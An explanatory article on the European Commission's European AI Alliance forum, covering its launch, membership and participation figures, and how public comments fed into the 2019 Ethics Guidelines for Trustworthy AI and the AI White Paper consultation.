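# The European AI Alliance: the European Commission's online forum for consultation on AI policy

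## What the Alliance was for and how it worked

The European AI Alliance was an online forum about artificial intelligence policy. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, opened it on 14 June 2018, and anyone interested in AI could join and post. The Alliance also held assemblies, the first in Brussels in June 2019. In October 2025, the Commission replaced it with the Apply AI Alliance, which focuses on the adoption of AI in economic sectors and public services.

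In its early years, the forum's main purpose was to supply comments to the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission had appointed the group's 52 members, from universities, companies and civil society, to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Much of the Alliance's design follows from its link to the group, though the Commission has not always described that link in the same way.

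### From the March 2018 call to the June launch

The Commission made the plan public on 9 March 2018, when it invited applications for the expert group. In that day's press release, the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence* (2018), the first task listed for the group was to advise on building a "broad and diverse community of stakeholders" called the European AI Alliance. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, which contains the full terms, provided for up to 30 experts and a much larger circle around them. The Commission ended up choosing 52 experts from nearly 500 applicants. Formally, the Alliance included both the experts and everyone who signed up through an online platform, but later usage mostly narrowed the name to the platform and the people on it.

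The call also set out a timetable that involved Alliance members at nearly every step. They would join in spring 2018, comment on draft ethics guidelines in the autumn, and see the guidelines presented at a first annual assembly early in 2019, where the Commission also hoped to gather "commitments" from them. They would then comment on the policy recommendations in the spring. The Commission therefore wanted members in two somewhat different roles, as critics of the guidelines and as early adopters.

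On 25 April 2018 the European Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. Its three strands were more investment in AI and wider use of it, preparation for its social and economic effects, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The section on ethics describes the Alliance as a framework in which "stakeholders and experts" would themselves develop the draft guidelines by the end of the year. The section on cooperation describes it as a broad platform for work on "all aspects of AI", where people would share good practice and encourage private investment. The Commission planned to set up the Alliance by July 2018 and expected it to gather views and also to "develop and implement common measures" to promote AI.

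The forum opened a few weeks before that deadline, with a smaller brief that no longer included the common measures. The launch notice, the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), assigns the drafting of the guidelines to the expert group, which consults Alliance members. The Alliance's remaining roles were to host broad debate about AI and its effects, give the experts feedback, and provide input for the Commission's own policy work.

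### What the Commission promised to do with comments

The promises about how input would be used differ in strength between documents. The call required the experts to reflect the input they received "in a faithful and balanced manner". The launch notice made a stronger promise that the Alliance's input "will be included in the Group's recommendations". On the platform's first About page, the European Commission told members that the experts "will use" their feedback and that the Commission itself would consider it when making policy.

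Nobody could have kept the launch notice's promise, taken literally, because a forum open to trade unions, software companies and consumer groups was bound to produce contradictory comments, and a single set of recommendations can't include them all. The wording in the call is more realistic, since a faithful summary can report a disagreement without settling it.

The call, the launch notice and the About page did not entitle members to a reply or require the experts to explain why they had rejected a suggestion. They also contained no rule for weighing a comment from an industry association with thousands of member firms against one from a single student. The experts' work was itself advisory, and according to a footnote in the call, the content of the group's documents "will not bind the Commission to any specific follow up". To affect policy, a comment that went through the experts therefore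 had to be accepted first by them and then by the Commission.

The call set stricter rules for the group's own documents. It required the Commission to publish agendas, minutes and participants' submissions where anyone could read them without registering, with the usual exceptions for confidential material.

In an early consultation in September 2018, for example, the Commission asked Alliance members for input ahead of an expert-group workshop, under five headings that ranged from "trusted AI" to AI infrastructure. It received forty replies. Commission staff put them all into a single file and presented it to the experts before they met, according to *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI*, a post on the Alliance's blog by Lucilla Sioli, the Commission director responsible for AI. Sioli agreed with many of the members' ideas in general terms and picked out one, a European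 certification chain for AI, as worth exploring. She also promised members video of the opening and closing sessions and a written record of the discussions.

Members could tell from the post that their comments had reached the experts, but not what the experts thought of any particular comment, apart from the favourable remark about certification.

### A forum and a consultation are different things

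The Alliance was a standing forum with no closing date, and members could raise subjects that the Commission had not asked about. A public consultation, by contrast, is a time-limited call for comments on a particular document or set of questions. The European Commission's (2023) guidance on stakeholder consultation sets its length at 12 weeks. A "call for evidence", a shorter notice that describes a planned initiative and invites feedback, stays open for four weeks if it runs alone, and the Commission translates it into all EU languages. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission's guidelines require a factual summary within eight weeks after a public consultation. The same article urged the Commission to also publish summaries of its other consultation activities, such as stakeholder meetings and targeted consultations.

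These rules don't guarantee influence, but they result in a fixed set of submissions and a summary that can be compared with the final text. A discussion thread provides neither, so someone who posted a good argument in the Alliance's forum in March 2022, for example, had no particular document to check for it afterwards.

Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU institutions to maintain "an open, transparent and regular dialogue" with civil society, and requires the Commission to consult the parties concerned. The EU treaties do not prescribe a forum for this consultation.

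In practice the two forms overlapped, because the Commission also ran consultations through the Alliance's website. The best-known one concerned the draft ethics guidelines. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group at the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that both members and non-members could respond to it. This matters for any count of the Alliance's work, because contributors to a consultation may never have registered as members of the forum.

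### Joining and posting

The Alliance ran on Futurium, the Commission's website for online policy communities. *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023) traces Futurium to Digital Futures, a foresight project that the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, ran from 2011 to 2013. The project explored possible futures in a structured way to inform policy. When it ended, DG CONNECT kept the site and used it to experiment with ways of bringing evidence and outside participants into policymaking.

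Futurium consists of separate communities, and the Alliance was one of them. The site has 97 communities as of July 2026, according to its About page. The European Commission starts each one, and up to three community managers set its rules and keep it active. Anyone can browse a public community, but only members can comment or create content.

To post in the Alliance, a person first needed an EU Login, the account for the Commission's online services, and then had to fill in a membership form. According to Rugani, applicants had to give their country, choose an interest to represent, and say whether they were joining in their own name or for an organisation. Optional questions asked why they wanted to join and what they would contribute, and about their Twitter account.

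The interest field had twelve options:

- government
- public international organisations
- consumer organisations
- industry
- consultancy
- professional associations
- NGOs
- academia
- think tanks
- trade unions
- financial institutions
- organisations representing churches and religious communities

People could join in their own name, but they still had to pick one of the twelve categories, none of which was for ordinary citizens. This seems an odd gap in a forum that the Commission advertised as open to everyone, and it makes the categories an unreliable guide to how many members spoke only for themselves.

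Someone on the Commission's side then had to approve the request. According to Rugani, this usually took no more than a few hours. A later Commission page, *The European AI Alliance*, tells applicants only that validation "can take some time" and that they will receive an email.

Once inside, members found several sections. The table combines the European Commission's early About page with Rugani's description from 2023.

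| Section | What it held | Who could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Open-ended discussion among members | Any member |
| Blog | At first, news of the Commission's work and requests for feedback; by 2023, articles by policymakers, experts and guests | At first the Commission and the experts, with members responding; by 2023 also members, once the editors had approved the post |
| Documents | Official papers from the Commission, national governments and international organisations | No stated route for members |
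| Open library | Reports, papers and other material on AI | Any member, by upload or link |
| Trustworthy AI in practice | Examples of good practice in building trustworthy AI (in Rugani's account only) | Members |
| Events | Meetings, conferences and webinars | The Commission and members, with moderators checking relevance |

The early site also had two directories, one of the 52 experts and one of everybody who had signed up.

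The difference between the blog and the forum was important for anyone who wanted to influence policy. The Commission and the experts used the blog to ask members questions, so a reply there answered something an official or an expert had asked. The forum was for conversation among members, though experts could take part. *Engage with the European AI Alliance* (2021), a notice from the AI-on-Demand Platform, describes members holding discussions "with each other and the experts". But the experts, who were unpaid and had two reports to write, did not have to answer.

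### Who steered whom

The founding documents give the expert group the role of steering the Alliance. Under the March 2018 call, the group "shall steer the AI Alliance's work", and according to the accompanying web page, the European Commission's *Call for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the experts are to "serve as the steering group" for the forum. The Alliance's first About page and the group's entry in the Commission's register of expert groups describe the same arrangement. The register entry survives in a copy, EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

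The experts heard much the same at their first meeting, on 27 June 2018. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Sioli presented three deliverables: the draft ethics guidelines, a policy and investment strategy, and engagement with the Alliance. She said the platform was important for engaging stakeholders and publishing the working groups' results as they emerged, and strongly encouraged the experts to blog about their work. Smuha then explained the experts' role in driving communication through the platform. A thousand people had already signed up, and she described them as "an important audience" as well as a source of feedback.

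The word "audience" implies that the Commission was asking the experts to talk to the Alliance at least as much as to listen to it. When someone at the meeting asked how to balance top-down and bottom-up perspectives, the Commission replied that the working groups should set their own procedures, interact with a broad range of stakeholders and "integrate all good ideas", which left the experts to judge which ideas were good.

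The third deliverable soon lost its status as a main deliverable. The activity report in the register entry lists only two, the guidelines and the recommendations, and describes Alliance members as a source of input for both. Smuha's 2019 article also lists two.

Later descriptions put more emphasis on the members. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (April 2019) gives the Alliance's purpose as "to provide broader input" for the experts' work, and the AI-on-Demand Platform's 2021 notice describes the forum's initial scope as giving feedback to the experts. Both fit the 2018 arrangement, in which the expert group steered the Alliance and collected its members' views. The Commission's later page on the Alliance, in a version saved in April 2025, reverses this relationship by saying that the forum "was initially created to steer the work of" the expert group.

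Rugani repeats this version, writing that the Alliance "literally steered" the experts. He cites the Commission's web page on the Alliance, so his article is not independent support for the claim.

The 2018 version is more reliable because it comes from the documents that set up both bodies and matches the powers each had. The director-general of DG CONNECT appointed the experts, and the group acted at the department's request. The experts adopted their texts by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. People who had signed up to the platform had no vote and no say in appointments. The later page may mean only that members' comments helped to guide the experts, but showing that influence would require evidence from the texts the experts produced.

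## Who joined and how much they took part

There is little public record of how much members wrote on the forum. Most figures quoted for the Alliance count other activities that are easily confused with posting or commenting, such as registering, answering a consultation or attending an event. People could answer consultations and attend events without being members, but they had to join to post or comment. A conference with 2,000 participants therefore doesn't show how many people discussed policy on the forum.

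### Membership

The earliest membership figure is about 1,000, for late June 2018. Renda's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives 2,656 members on 4 February 2019. This is the only exact figure available, and Rugani's article repeats it. The next figure, "over 4,000 members", is from AI4Europe, the website of the AI-on-Demand Platform. The page mentions the October 2020 assembly but not the September 2021 conference, so it probably dates from between the two. Some of its sentences match the Commission's own page on the Alliance word for word, so the number may well have come from the Commission too.

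On these figures, growth slowed a lot. The first thousand members joined in two weeks. From then until February 2019, seven or eight people joined a day on average, and after that about two.

No later membership total seems to be public. In the April 2025 version of its page about the Alliance, the European Commission describes a "vibrant community" but doesn't give its size. None of the totals shows how many members came back after signing up.

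The membership form required a country and an interest group, but the Commission does not appear to have published a breakdown of members by either. In a survey of the EU's AI policies and funding, Stix (2021) lists civil society, trade unions, companies, non-profits and consumer organisations among the members, but gives no numbers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether industry outnumbered NGOs, or what share of members worked in Brussels. Someone could have tried to count from the early site's public member directory, but nobody seems to have done so. The Commission did publish a breakdown of the 1,215 responses to its 2020 White Paper consultation, but those respondents were a different group.

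### Assemblies and conferences

The first assembly, in Brussels on 26 June 2019, drew more than 500 participants, according to *The registration to the second European AI Alliance Assembly are open* (2020), a notice on the self-driving vehicle website Connected Automated Driving.

The second assembly took place online on 9 October 2020, and the Commission has published two attendance figures for it. The Commission's official event report, *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020), gives a figure of 1,900 online participants. On the event's web page, the Commission reports that over 1,400 viewers followed the assembly live, and Rugani uses that number. The Commission does not explain the difference. The larger figure may include people who joined only one of the parallel workshops, but that is a guess.

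According to the report, the participants came from 52 countries, including all 27 EU member states and countries as far away as Bhutan and Honduras. This is the best geographic information available on the Alliance's public, though it covers an audience rather than the membership. Audience members could answer online polls and, in the workshops, ask the panellists questions. The Commission published the answers to the first plenary's polls as word clouds, which show the most common words but not how many people replied.

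The Commission counts the High-Level Conference on AI, held in Slovenia on 14 and 15 September 2021, as the Alliance's third assembly. According to Rugani, the conference had about 2,000 participants and over 80 speakers.

There seems to be no public attendance figure for the fourth assembly, held in Madrid in November 2023. The European Commission's *4th European AI Alliance Assembly* (2023) invited people to take part online or in person, with limited seats available on a first-come, first-served basis. According to La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023), a Spanish government notice, the event culminated in a declaration on AI cooperation that twelve European and Latin American countries signed. Governments reached that agreement in a closed-door session, so members and online viewers had no visible part in the assembly's most concrete result.

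The European Commission's page about the Alliance gives average yearly attendance as 500 people in person and 1,000 online, but doesn't give the numbers behind these averages. They probably exclude the Madrid assembly, which the page still describes as a future event. The in-person average matches attendance in Brussels. The online average is well below the figures for 2020 and 2021, and can be right only if other events, such as the two in 2022, had much smaller online audiences.

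### How many members answered a consultation?

The closest thing to a participation rate comes from the consultation on the draft Ethics Guidelines, which ran from 18 December 2018 to 1 February 2019 and drew 506 contributions. Three days after it closed, the Alliance had 2,656 members:

506 ÷ 2,656 ≈ 0.19

At most about 19% of members sent in a contribution, and that assumes every contribution came from a different member. Non-members could also reply, and the European Commission later told Alliance members that the comments had come from a wide array of European and international contributors. If half of the contributors were non-members, fewer than 10% of members sent one in. Nobody seems to have published how many contributors were members. However, more members may have worked on the replies than sent them, because an organisation could send a single reply on behalf of several registered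 colleagues.

A response from 19% of members, or about one in five, would have been good, because commenting on a long ethics document over the Christmas holidays takes real work. A response from one in twenty would look much weaker, and the published numbers are compatible with both.

The September 2018 request for workshop input drew a smaller response, with forty replies. The Alliance already had about a thousand members by the end of June, so the response rate was at most about 4%.

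### How active was the forum?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of the forum's posts, replies or repeat posters. Existing accounts are mostly descriptive. According to AI4Europe, members contributed to "a daily exchange of views". Rugani thinks highly of the Alliance and reviewed the site section by section, but does not count the posts in any section.

The successor's site on Futurium still carries old posts from the Alliance, such as one by Mauritz Kop from May 2019 on AI impact assessment, and it shows how many posts have each of the editors' tags. A copy of the site from April 2026 lists 189 posts under "study", 133 under "blog" and only 26 under "discussion". Another copy from that spring has nearly the same counts.

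The 42 editors' tags in the April copy were used 1,079 times in total. One post can carry several tags, so the number of tagged posts must be lower. That is fewer than twelve tagged posts a month over the almost eight years since the launch, which seems too few for a daily exchange unless most of it took place in comments or untagged posts.

The tag counts are a crude measure, though. They mix the Alliance's posts with newer ones from its successor, and they leave out any posts that the editors did not tag or the Commission did not carry over. The tags are also applied loosely. For example, the Commission's notice about the agenda of the 2020 assembly is tagged "Study".

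Replies are even harder to count, and only scattered examples are available. When the European Commission shared the report on the 2020 event in its post *2nd European AI Alliance Assembly*, it asked members what the third assembly should focus on. The stored copy shows no answers. A post about Stix's *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021), an academic paper on turning ethics principles into policy, has no visible comments either. Under the Commission's *Online Agenda of 2nd European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020), someone who appears to be an organiser helps a member with a file that would not download.

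Members raised bolder subjects in the forum section. An April 2025 copy on the European Commission's site includes two threads. In one, a member asks whether new AI technologies are useful today and answers "Probably not". In the other, a member calls for the EU to run its own certification platform. The copy doesn't show whether anyone replied to either thread.

Some people who posted were policy professionals with their own work to publicise. Two weeks after the launch, for example, Renda used the events section of the European Commission's site to announce a meeting of the CEPS task force on AI.

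The examples and the tags are both consistent with people using the forum to publish material more often than to argue about it. But a handful of posts can't establish how active the forum was over seven years, and stored copies may lack comments that readers of the live site could see.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a post about Futurium as a whole, the Futurium user Valente makes the related complaint that hardly anyone uses members' contributions. He credits the site with "thousands of contributions" since 2018 and considers some of them as good as think-tank working papers. He reports that a search of three academic databases and recent EU documents found almost no citations of members' posts, but he does not give his search terms or counts, so the result is difficult to check.

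The post drew one long reply, from a user who thought that Futurium was working as intended, as an open public square rather than an archive. Valente answered about four hours later, and no one else joined the argument.

### The opposite worry

Stix wrote her survey while the draft guidelines were still out for comment, when the Alliance had been growing quickly. She feared that the "sheer number of members" might make the platform hard to manage, "dilute reasonable voices" and eventually reduce its impact. She still saw the Alliance as a leading attempt at a dialogue across European society.

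Good posts don't seem to have been lost among too many others on the forum, since a dozen tagged posts a month is not many. Some posts have no visible reply, which suggests that careful contributors had more reason to worry about getting no response than about being crowded out.

Her worry fits the consultations better. If the 52 experts had divided the 506 contributions equally, each would have had about ten to read. But somebody had to read all 506 to compare the arguments properly, and every new contributor, member or not, would have added to that load.

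### Why members may have stayed quiet

Several explanations are plausible, but there seems to be no survey of members to test them.

The registration steps are probably the weakest explanation, since a thousand people completed them in two weeks. They also can't explain why people who had completed them then wrote nothing, though they may have deterred casual visitors who had a single comment to make. On the early site, the European Commission also warned members that a contribution could take up to 30 minutes to appear, which must have slowed discussion.

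Language may have kept some people from taking part, though the evidence is indirect. Futurium offers its menus in 24 languages but doesn't translate posts, and the posts described above are in English even when the menus are in Estonian, Lithuanian or Maltese. People who read English well but don't like writing it in public under their own names could easily have stayed out, but nobody has measured how many did.

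Members also received no pay for commenting. An industry association's policy officer can comment as part of the job, while a nurse or small-business owner has to do it in their free time. Valente adds that academics get little credit for posts on Futurium, so the best contributors take their work to journals and online paper archives. He offers no data on who left. His critic replies that practitioners care about having an effect, not about their CVs.

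The lack of a promised reply is the best documented of these possible causes, though its effect on members is still a guess. The problem may have become worse after the expert group finished its work in July 2020, because the Commission had first invited members' comments for that group to read.

The consultation on the draft guidelines drew 506 contributions in about six weeks. By a rough comparison, the forum would have needed more than three years to collect as many posts at the rate the tag counts suggest. The consultation had a deadline, and a group of experts would revise the text afterwards, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that people could respond without joining anything.

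## How comments reached the Ethics Guidelines

Outside comments are easier to trace in the Ethics Guidelines than anywhere else in the Alliance's record. The expert group published a draft before the consultation and a final text after it, along with a summary of how it had handled the comments. The experts clearly made many changes that commenters had asked for. It is harder to tell how many of those changes they made because of the comments, since EU governments and the experts themselves were asking for changes during the same weeks.

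### From the draft to the final text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December 2018. According to The Wheel's *Feedback Being Sought on Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a notice for Irish charities, the draft already took account of many discussions on the Alliance. The draft shows little sign of this where the experts explain their sources. Its five ethical principles come from AI4People, a project that had condensed several dozen earlier principles. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, one of the 52 experts, was the lead author of the paper that the draft cites for the five principles.

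The experts asked for "specific input" on a list of critical concerns, such as identifying people without their consent, and on a passage about long-term risks. They said they had not reached agreement on either. They also invited suggestions for the assessment list, a set of questions for developers in the draft's last chapter.

The original deadline for comments was 18 January 2019. In the announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Have your say* reproduces, EU commissioner Mariya Gabriel urged people to "join the European AI Alliance" and send feedback. The deadline later moved to 1 February, which gave people 45 days instead of 31.

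The 506 contributions came in through a web form. The Commission published those whose writers agreed, some anonymously. One contribution came from CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, which had nine experts on ethical, legal and social issues analyse the draft and write its official response.

On 22 January, between the two deadlines, the expert group also met representatives of the member states, who had feedback of their own.

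The timetable after that was tight. Slides that Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher and member of the group, used for a European Parliament panel show that the group was supposed to process the comments, make a first round of changes and pick out the main points for discussion by 14 February. At that day's meeting it would aim to agree in principle on two of the three chapters. This gave the group thirteen days after the deadline to process 506 contributions, although some must have arrived well before then. The group then had until late February to work through the rest of the feedback and prepare a summary with its replies, and until 19 March to finish the text.

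The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, and the summary appeared on the Alliance's platform the same day. Contributors could read in it how the group had dealt with the main points, an account that people posting in the forum could not expect.

### What the experts changed

Rugani lists the changes that he attributes to the consultation. The main ones are:

- The experts dropped the principle that AI should "do good". They decided that it could not be a moral imperative in every case, for example in basic research. The final text still names individual and collective wellbeing as a goal.
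- They added a requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing, which treats the environment and other sentient beings as stakeholders.
- They wrote a section on tensions between ethical principles.
- They brought the terminology into line with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.
- They made the links between the chapters clearer and called for particular attention to the working environment.

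The total number of requirements fell from ten to seven, which hides the addition. Matching the two lists by subject suggests that the experts merged the old requirements into six and then added one:

| Final text | Draft |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance |
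| Transparency | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No separate requirement |
| Accountability | Accountability |

Before the consultation, the experts had already written under the "do no harm" principle that AI developers should keep the environment in mind, with a footnote on computing power and the mining of minerals for batteries. After the consultation, they gave the subject its own requirement. The assessment list turns each requirement into questions, so a developer who worked through the list would now have to think about the environment.

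The draft also covered tensions between principles, but only briefly. The experts had written that there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs" and advised organisations to document them. According to Smuha, commenters asked for more guidance, and the new section is firmer. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not be developed or used in that form.

Numerous commenters also complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law and, at worst, seemed to offer voluntary ethics in place of regulation. The group set up a small legal task force to review the document and remove that risk. In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components: an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and technical robustness. The final text made lawfulness a separate component, so AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. The experts also restated a point from the draft, that they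 did not mean the guidelines to replace or deter regulation.

Two smaller objections concerned the draft's vocabulary. Some people found the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow, because an ethical framework should cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it comes from. Others argued that trust exists only between people and makes no sense for a machine. The experts responded with a paragraph explaining that they also meant trust in the people and organisations around an AI system.

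It is much harder to trace one contributor's influence on the final text, especially when many others asked for the same change. The European Humanist Federation's *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, for example, opens with a complaint that key elements of the draft's introduction were missing or too shallow, which weakened everything built on it. The experts rewrote the two-part definition of trustworthy AI in that introduction, but Smuha connects the rewrite to the widespread complaint about ethics and law, so this evidence doesn't show that the Federation influenced it.

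The experts revised the draft but did not fundamentally change it. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, found many of the same core elements in both versions. The main differences it reported were a more streamlined framework and more detail on existing law and competing ethical requirements. Commenters had asked for more detail on both topics.

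### Where commenters disagreed

Some commenters found the draft's tone too negative about AI, while others found it too optimistic. Smuha reports this disagreement but does not explain how the experts settled it.

The sharpest division was over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can, and "artificial moral agents", which would form and act on their own moral judgements. The experts listed both in the draft as possible long-term concerns, along with artificial consciousness. They called these scenarios speculative and perhaps very improbable, but argued that the potential harm was high enough to justify spending resources on understanding the risks.

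This was one of the passages the experts had asked for help with, but the consultation provided little. Commenters were split in the same way as the experts, who kept arguing until the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the text.

*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members of the group, reports that the dispute ended after Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Only a footnote remained of the section, recording that some members saw AGI and similar developments as possible long-term risks while "many others consider this unrealistic". If this account is right, the threat to leave probably mattered more than anything in the 506 contributions, and outside commenters could not make such a threat.

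One commenter, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), responded to the draft in January and later helped Metzinger prepare some text for the guidelines, towards the end of the group's work. By his own account, they had no success with the final version. The published contributions are therefore an incomplete record of outside influence, since an outsider who knew one of the experts could work on the wording directly.

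### Industry and the charge of ethics washing

Critics of the guidelines often started with the membership of the expert group. Metzinger counts 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four philosophers among them. Klöver and Fanta also count 23 from companies, but they add lobbying associations to reach 26, exactly half the group. Metzinger's three numbers add up to all 52 members, so he must have counted these associations under academia or civil society.

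Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that it was too dominated by industry. The software company SAP, for example, had one of its AI experts in the group and belonged to a lobbying association with a seat there, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. Pachl also pointed out that the group had no academic expert on data protection. The switch to the GDPR's terminology is therefore a plausible case of commenters supplying expertise the group was short of.

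The most serious complaint about content concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, from the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. Their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry representatives then pressed for the term's removal, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association DigitalEurope, as a leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

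The public draft already dealt with the same four subjects under the heading "critical concerns", so some of the softening had probably happened before the consultation began. Commenters who wanted outright bans were asking the experts to reopen an internal dispute, which comments submitted through a web form were unlikely to achieve.

Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Haggstrom agreed with him. But Metzinger also called the guidelines "an excellent first step" and thought them much better than anything in China or the United States.

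Smuha replies that no camp could impose its views, because the group adopted the guidelines by consensus. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but none did. She adds that on the most controversial points, including AGI and the "do good" principle, members often did not split between industry and everyone else.

The dispute over long-term risks supports her, since the two people who threatened to leave over it were academics. But the consensus rule is a weaker defence against the complaint about red lines, because although it stops a minority from forcing a sentence into the text, it makes it easier for a determined minority to keep one out. That would have helped companies that wanted fewer commitments, as well as anyone else who wanted something deleted.

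Smuha responds to the charge of ethics washing by saying that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make law. In policy recommendations published in June 2019, the same experts urged the EU to consider binding rules, including mandatory traceability and checks before use for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

There is some evidence for the charge of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. In the draft, the experts gave May 2019 as the due date for the recommendations. They published them on 26 June, so the visible delay was a few weeks. The Commission proposed a binding law in 2021, which disappointed anyone who had hoped the guidelines would replace regulation. None of this addresses the separate complaint that the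 guidelines were too soft.

The group's composition mattered to outside commenters because its members decided which comments to accept. A consumer organisation could answer the consultation thoroughly and still have less say than a company with a seat. In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Stix suggests that the Commission could address this when appointing members, by directly choosing underrepresented organisations, such as the European Network Against Racism, outside its open calls. That seems a better remedy than a longer consultation.

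### How much credit the Alliance deserves

Rugani concludes, citing Renda, that the extensive consultation through the Alliance led the experts to be more ambitious and take a broader approach. The changes are better evidence of a broader approach than of greater ambition. The experts gave the environment its own requirement and made lawfulness a separate condition, but they also dropped a principle and reduced the section on long-term risks to a footnote. The clearest gain in ambition is the section on trade-offs, which sets out when organisations should stop.

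It is even harder to credit the changes to the Alliance as a community. The Alliance hosted and publicised the consultation, but many contributors may not have been members. The revision also drew on feedback from the member states and the experts' own second thoughts. For example, the experts already disagreed about the "do good" principle, so they might have dropped it without any outside comments.

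The evidence that commenters influenced the group is strongest where the group took a new step in response to them. The best example is the legal task force, which Smuha says the experts created to deal with the complaint about ethics and law. The section on trade-offs is another likely example. Smuha coordinated the group and had some interest in showing that it listened, but she is also open about the comments that had no effect.

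Stix thinks highly of the procedure. She points out that most bodies that write AI ethics principles ask for comments before they start writing, if at all. The expert group asked halfway through, while it could still change the text, and again after publication. In her view, this allowed outsiders to "co-create" the framework. That description seems generous for the first round, in which contributors filled in a form once and the experts then decided among themselves how to use the answers.

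### The pilot and ALTAI

The second round concerned the assessment list. The experts had planned to test it on a few practical cases before publishing the final guidelines, but they ran out of time. They were reluctant to release it untested, so they proposed a pilot, and the Commission agreed. The pilot ran from 26 June 2019, the day of the first Alliance assembly, to 1 December.

People were now commenting on something they could use. The list contains questions such as whether a developer has assessed the forms of attack to which a system could be vulnerable. A company could put that question to its own engineers and report back if nobody knew how to answer it. According to *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, feedback came through three channels:

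- 50 in-depth interviews with selected companies, each lasting a day
- two quantitative surveys, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents
- a dedicated space on the Alliance where people could submit feedback

Rugani says that over 350 "stakeholders" took part and elsewhere, drawing on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, gives the number as more than 350 "organisations". Neither figure is broken down by channel. If the total includes the interviewed companies, they made up about one in seven participants. The total can't be added to the 506 contributions to the earlier consultation, since some organisations may have taken part in both.

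The expert group published the revised list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. Smuha had expected it in the first half of that year. Rugani describes it as much more detailed than the 2019 version. It is better adapted to particular uses of AI and has more guidance on complying with the law and on procedures for specific risks. The group also produced a web version, available through the Alliance's platform.

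Rugani attributes the improvement largely to the work of the Alliance. That is doubtful, because the Alliance's feedback space was only one of the pilot's three channels and probably not the most informative. A company interviewed for a whole day could explain where the questions failed in far more detail than someone writing a post. Companies had to be selected for the interviews, whereas anyone could join the Alliance, so the most detailed feedback came from the less open part of the pilot.

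## The White Paper, the AI Act and the 2025 replacement

In February 2020 the Commission began to move from voluntary guidelines towards law with a White Paper that set out options for regulating AI. People could comment on the options from 19 February to 14 June. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission has credited the Alliance with a part in this work, but most of the consultation that can be traced took place outside the forum.

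### Who answered the White Paper consultation

The Commission counted 1,215 contributions. Rugani quotes its breakdown from the memorandum that accompanied the proposed Act:

| Type of respondent | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| Civil society | 160 | 13% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
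| Others | 72 | 6% |

The civil society group consisted of 129 NGOs, 22 trade unions and nine consumer organisations. *Commission* (Wahl 2020), a summary on the legal news site eucrim, gives a slightly higher total of more than 1,250. The difference may come from written contributions without a completed questionnaire, but that is a guess.

Most respondents wanted some legal change. A new framework was supported by 42%, while 33% thought existing laws might need changes and 3% considered them fully sufficient. Some 43% wanted to limit compulsory requirements to high-risk AI, and 31% doubted that limit. For enforcement, 62% favoured checks both before and after a system reaches the market.

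These percentages depend on who chose to reply. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of the submissions, from businesses, NGOs, research institutes and other non-state organisations based in the EU. All types of organisation had concerns about AI and supported some regulation. Businesses were less worried than the others and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. If more companies from those countries had replied, the results would probably have shown less concern about AI and less support for strict rules.

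### Did the answers come through the Alliance?

Rugani writes that the Alliance "played once more a crucial function" in this consultation, because the contributions came through "the online questionnaire and communication channels of the AI Alliance". The Commission uses almost the same words on its page about the Alliance, which Rugani cites elsewhere in his article, so the two statements probably count as one source.

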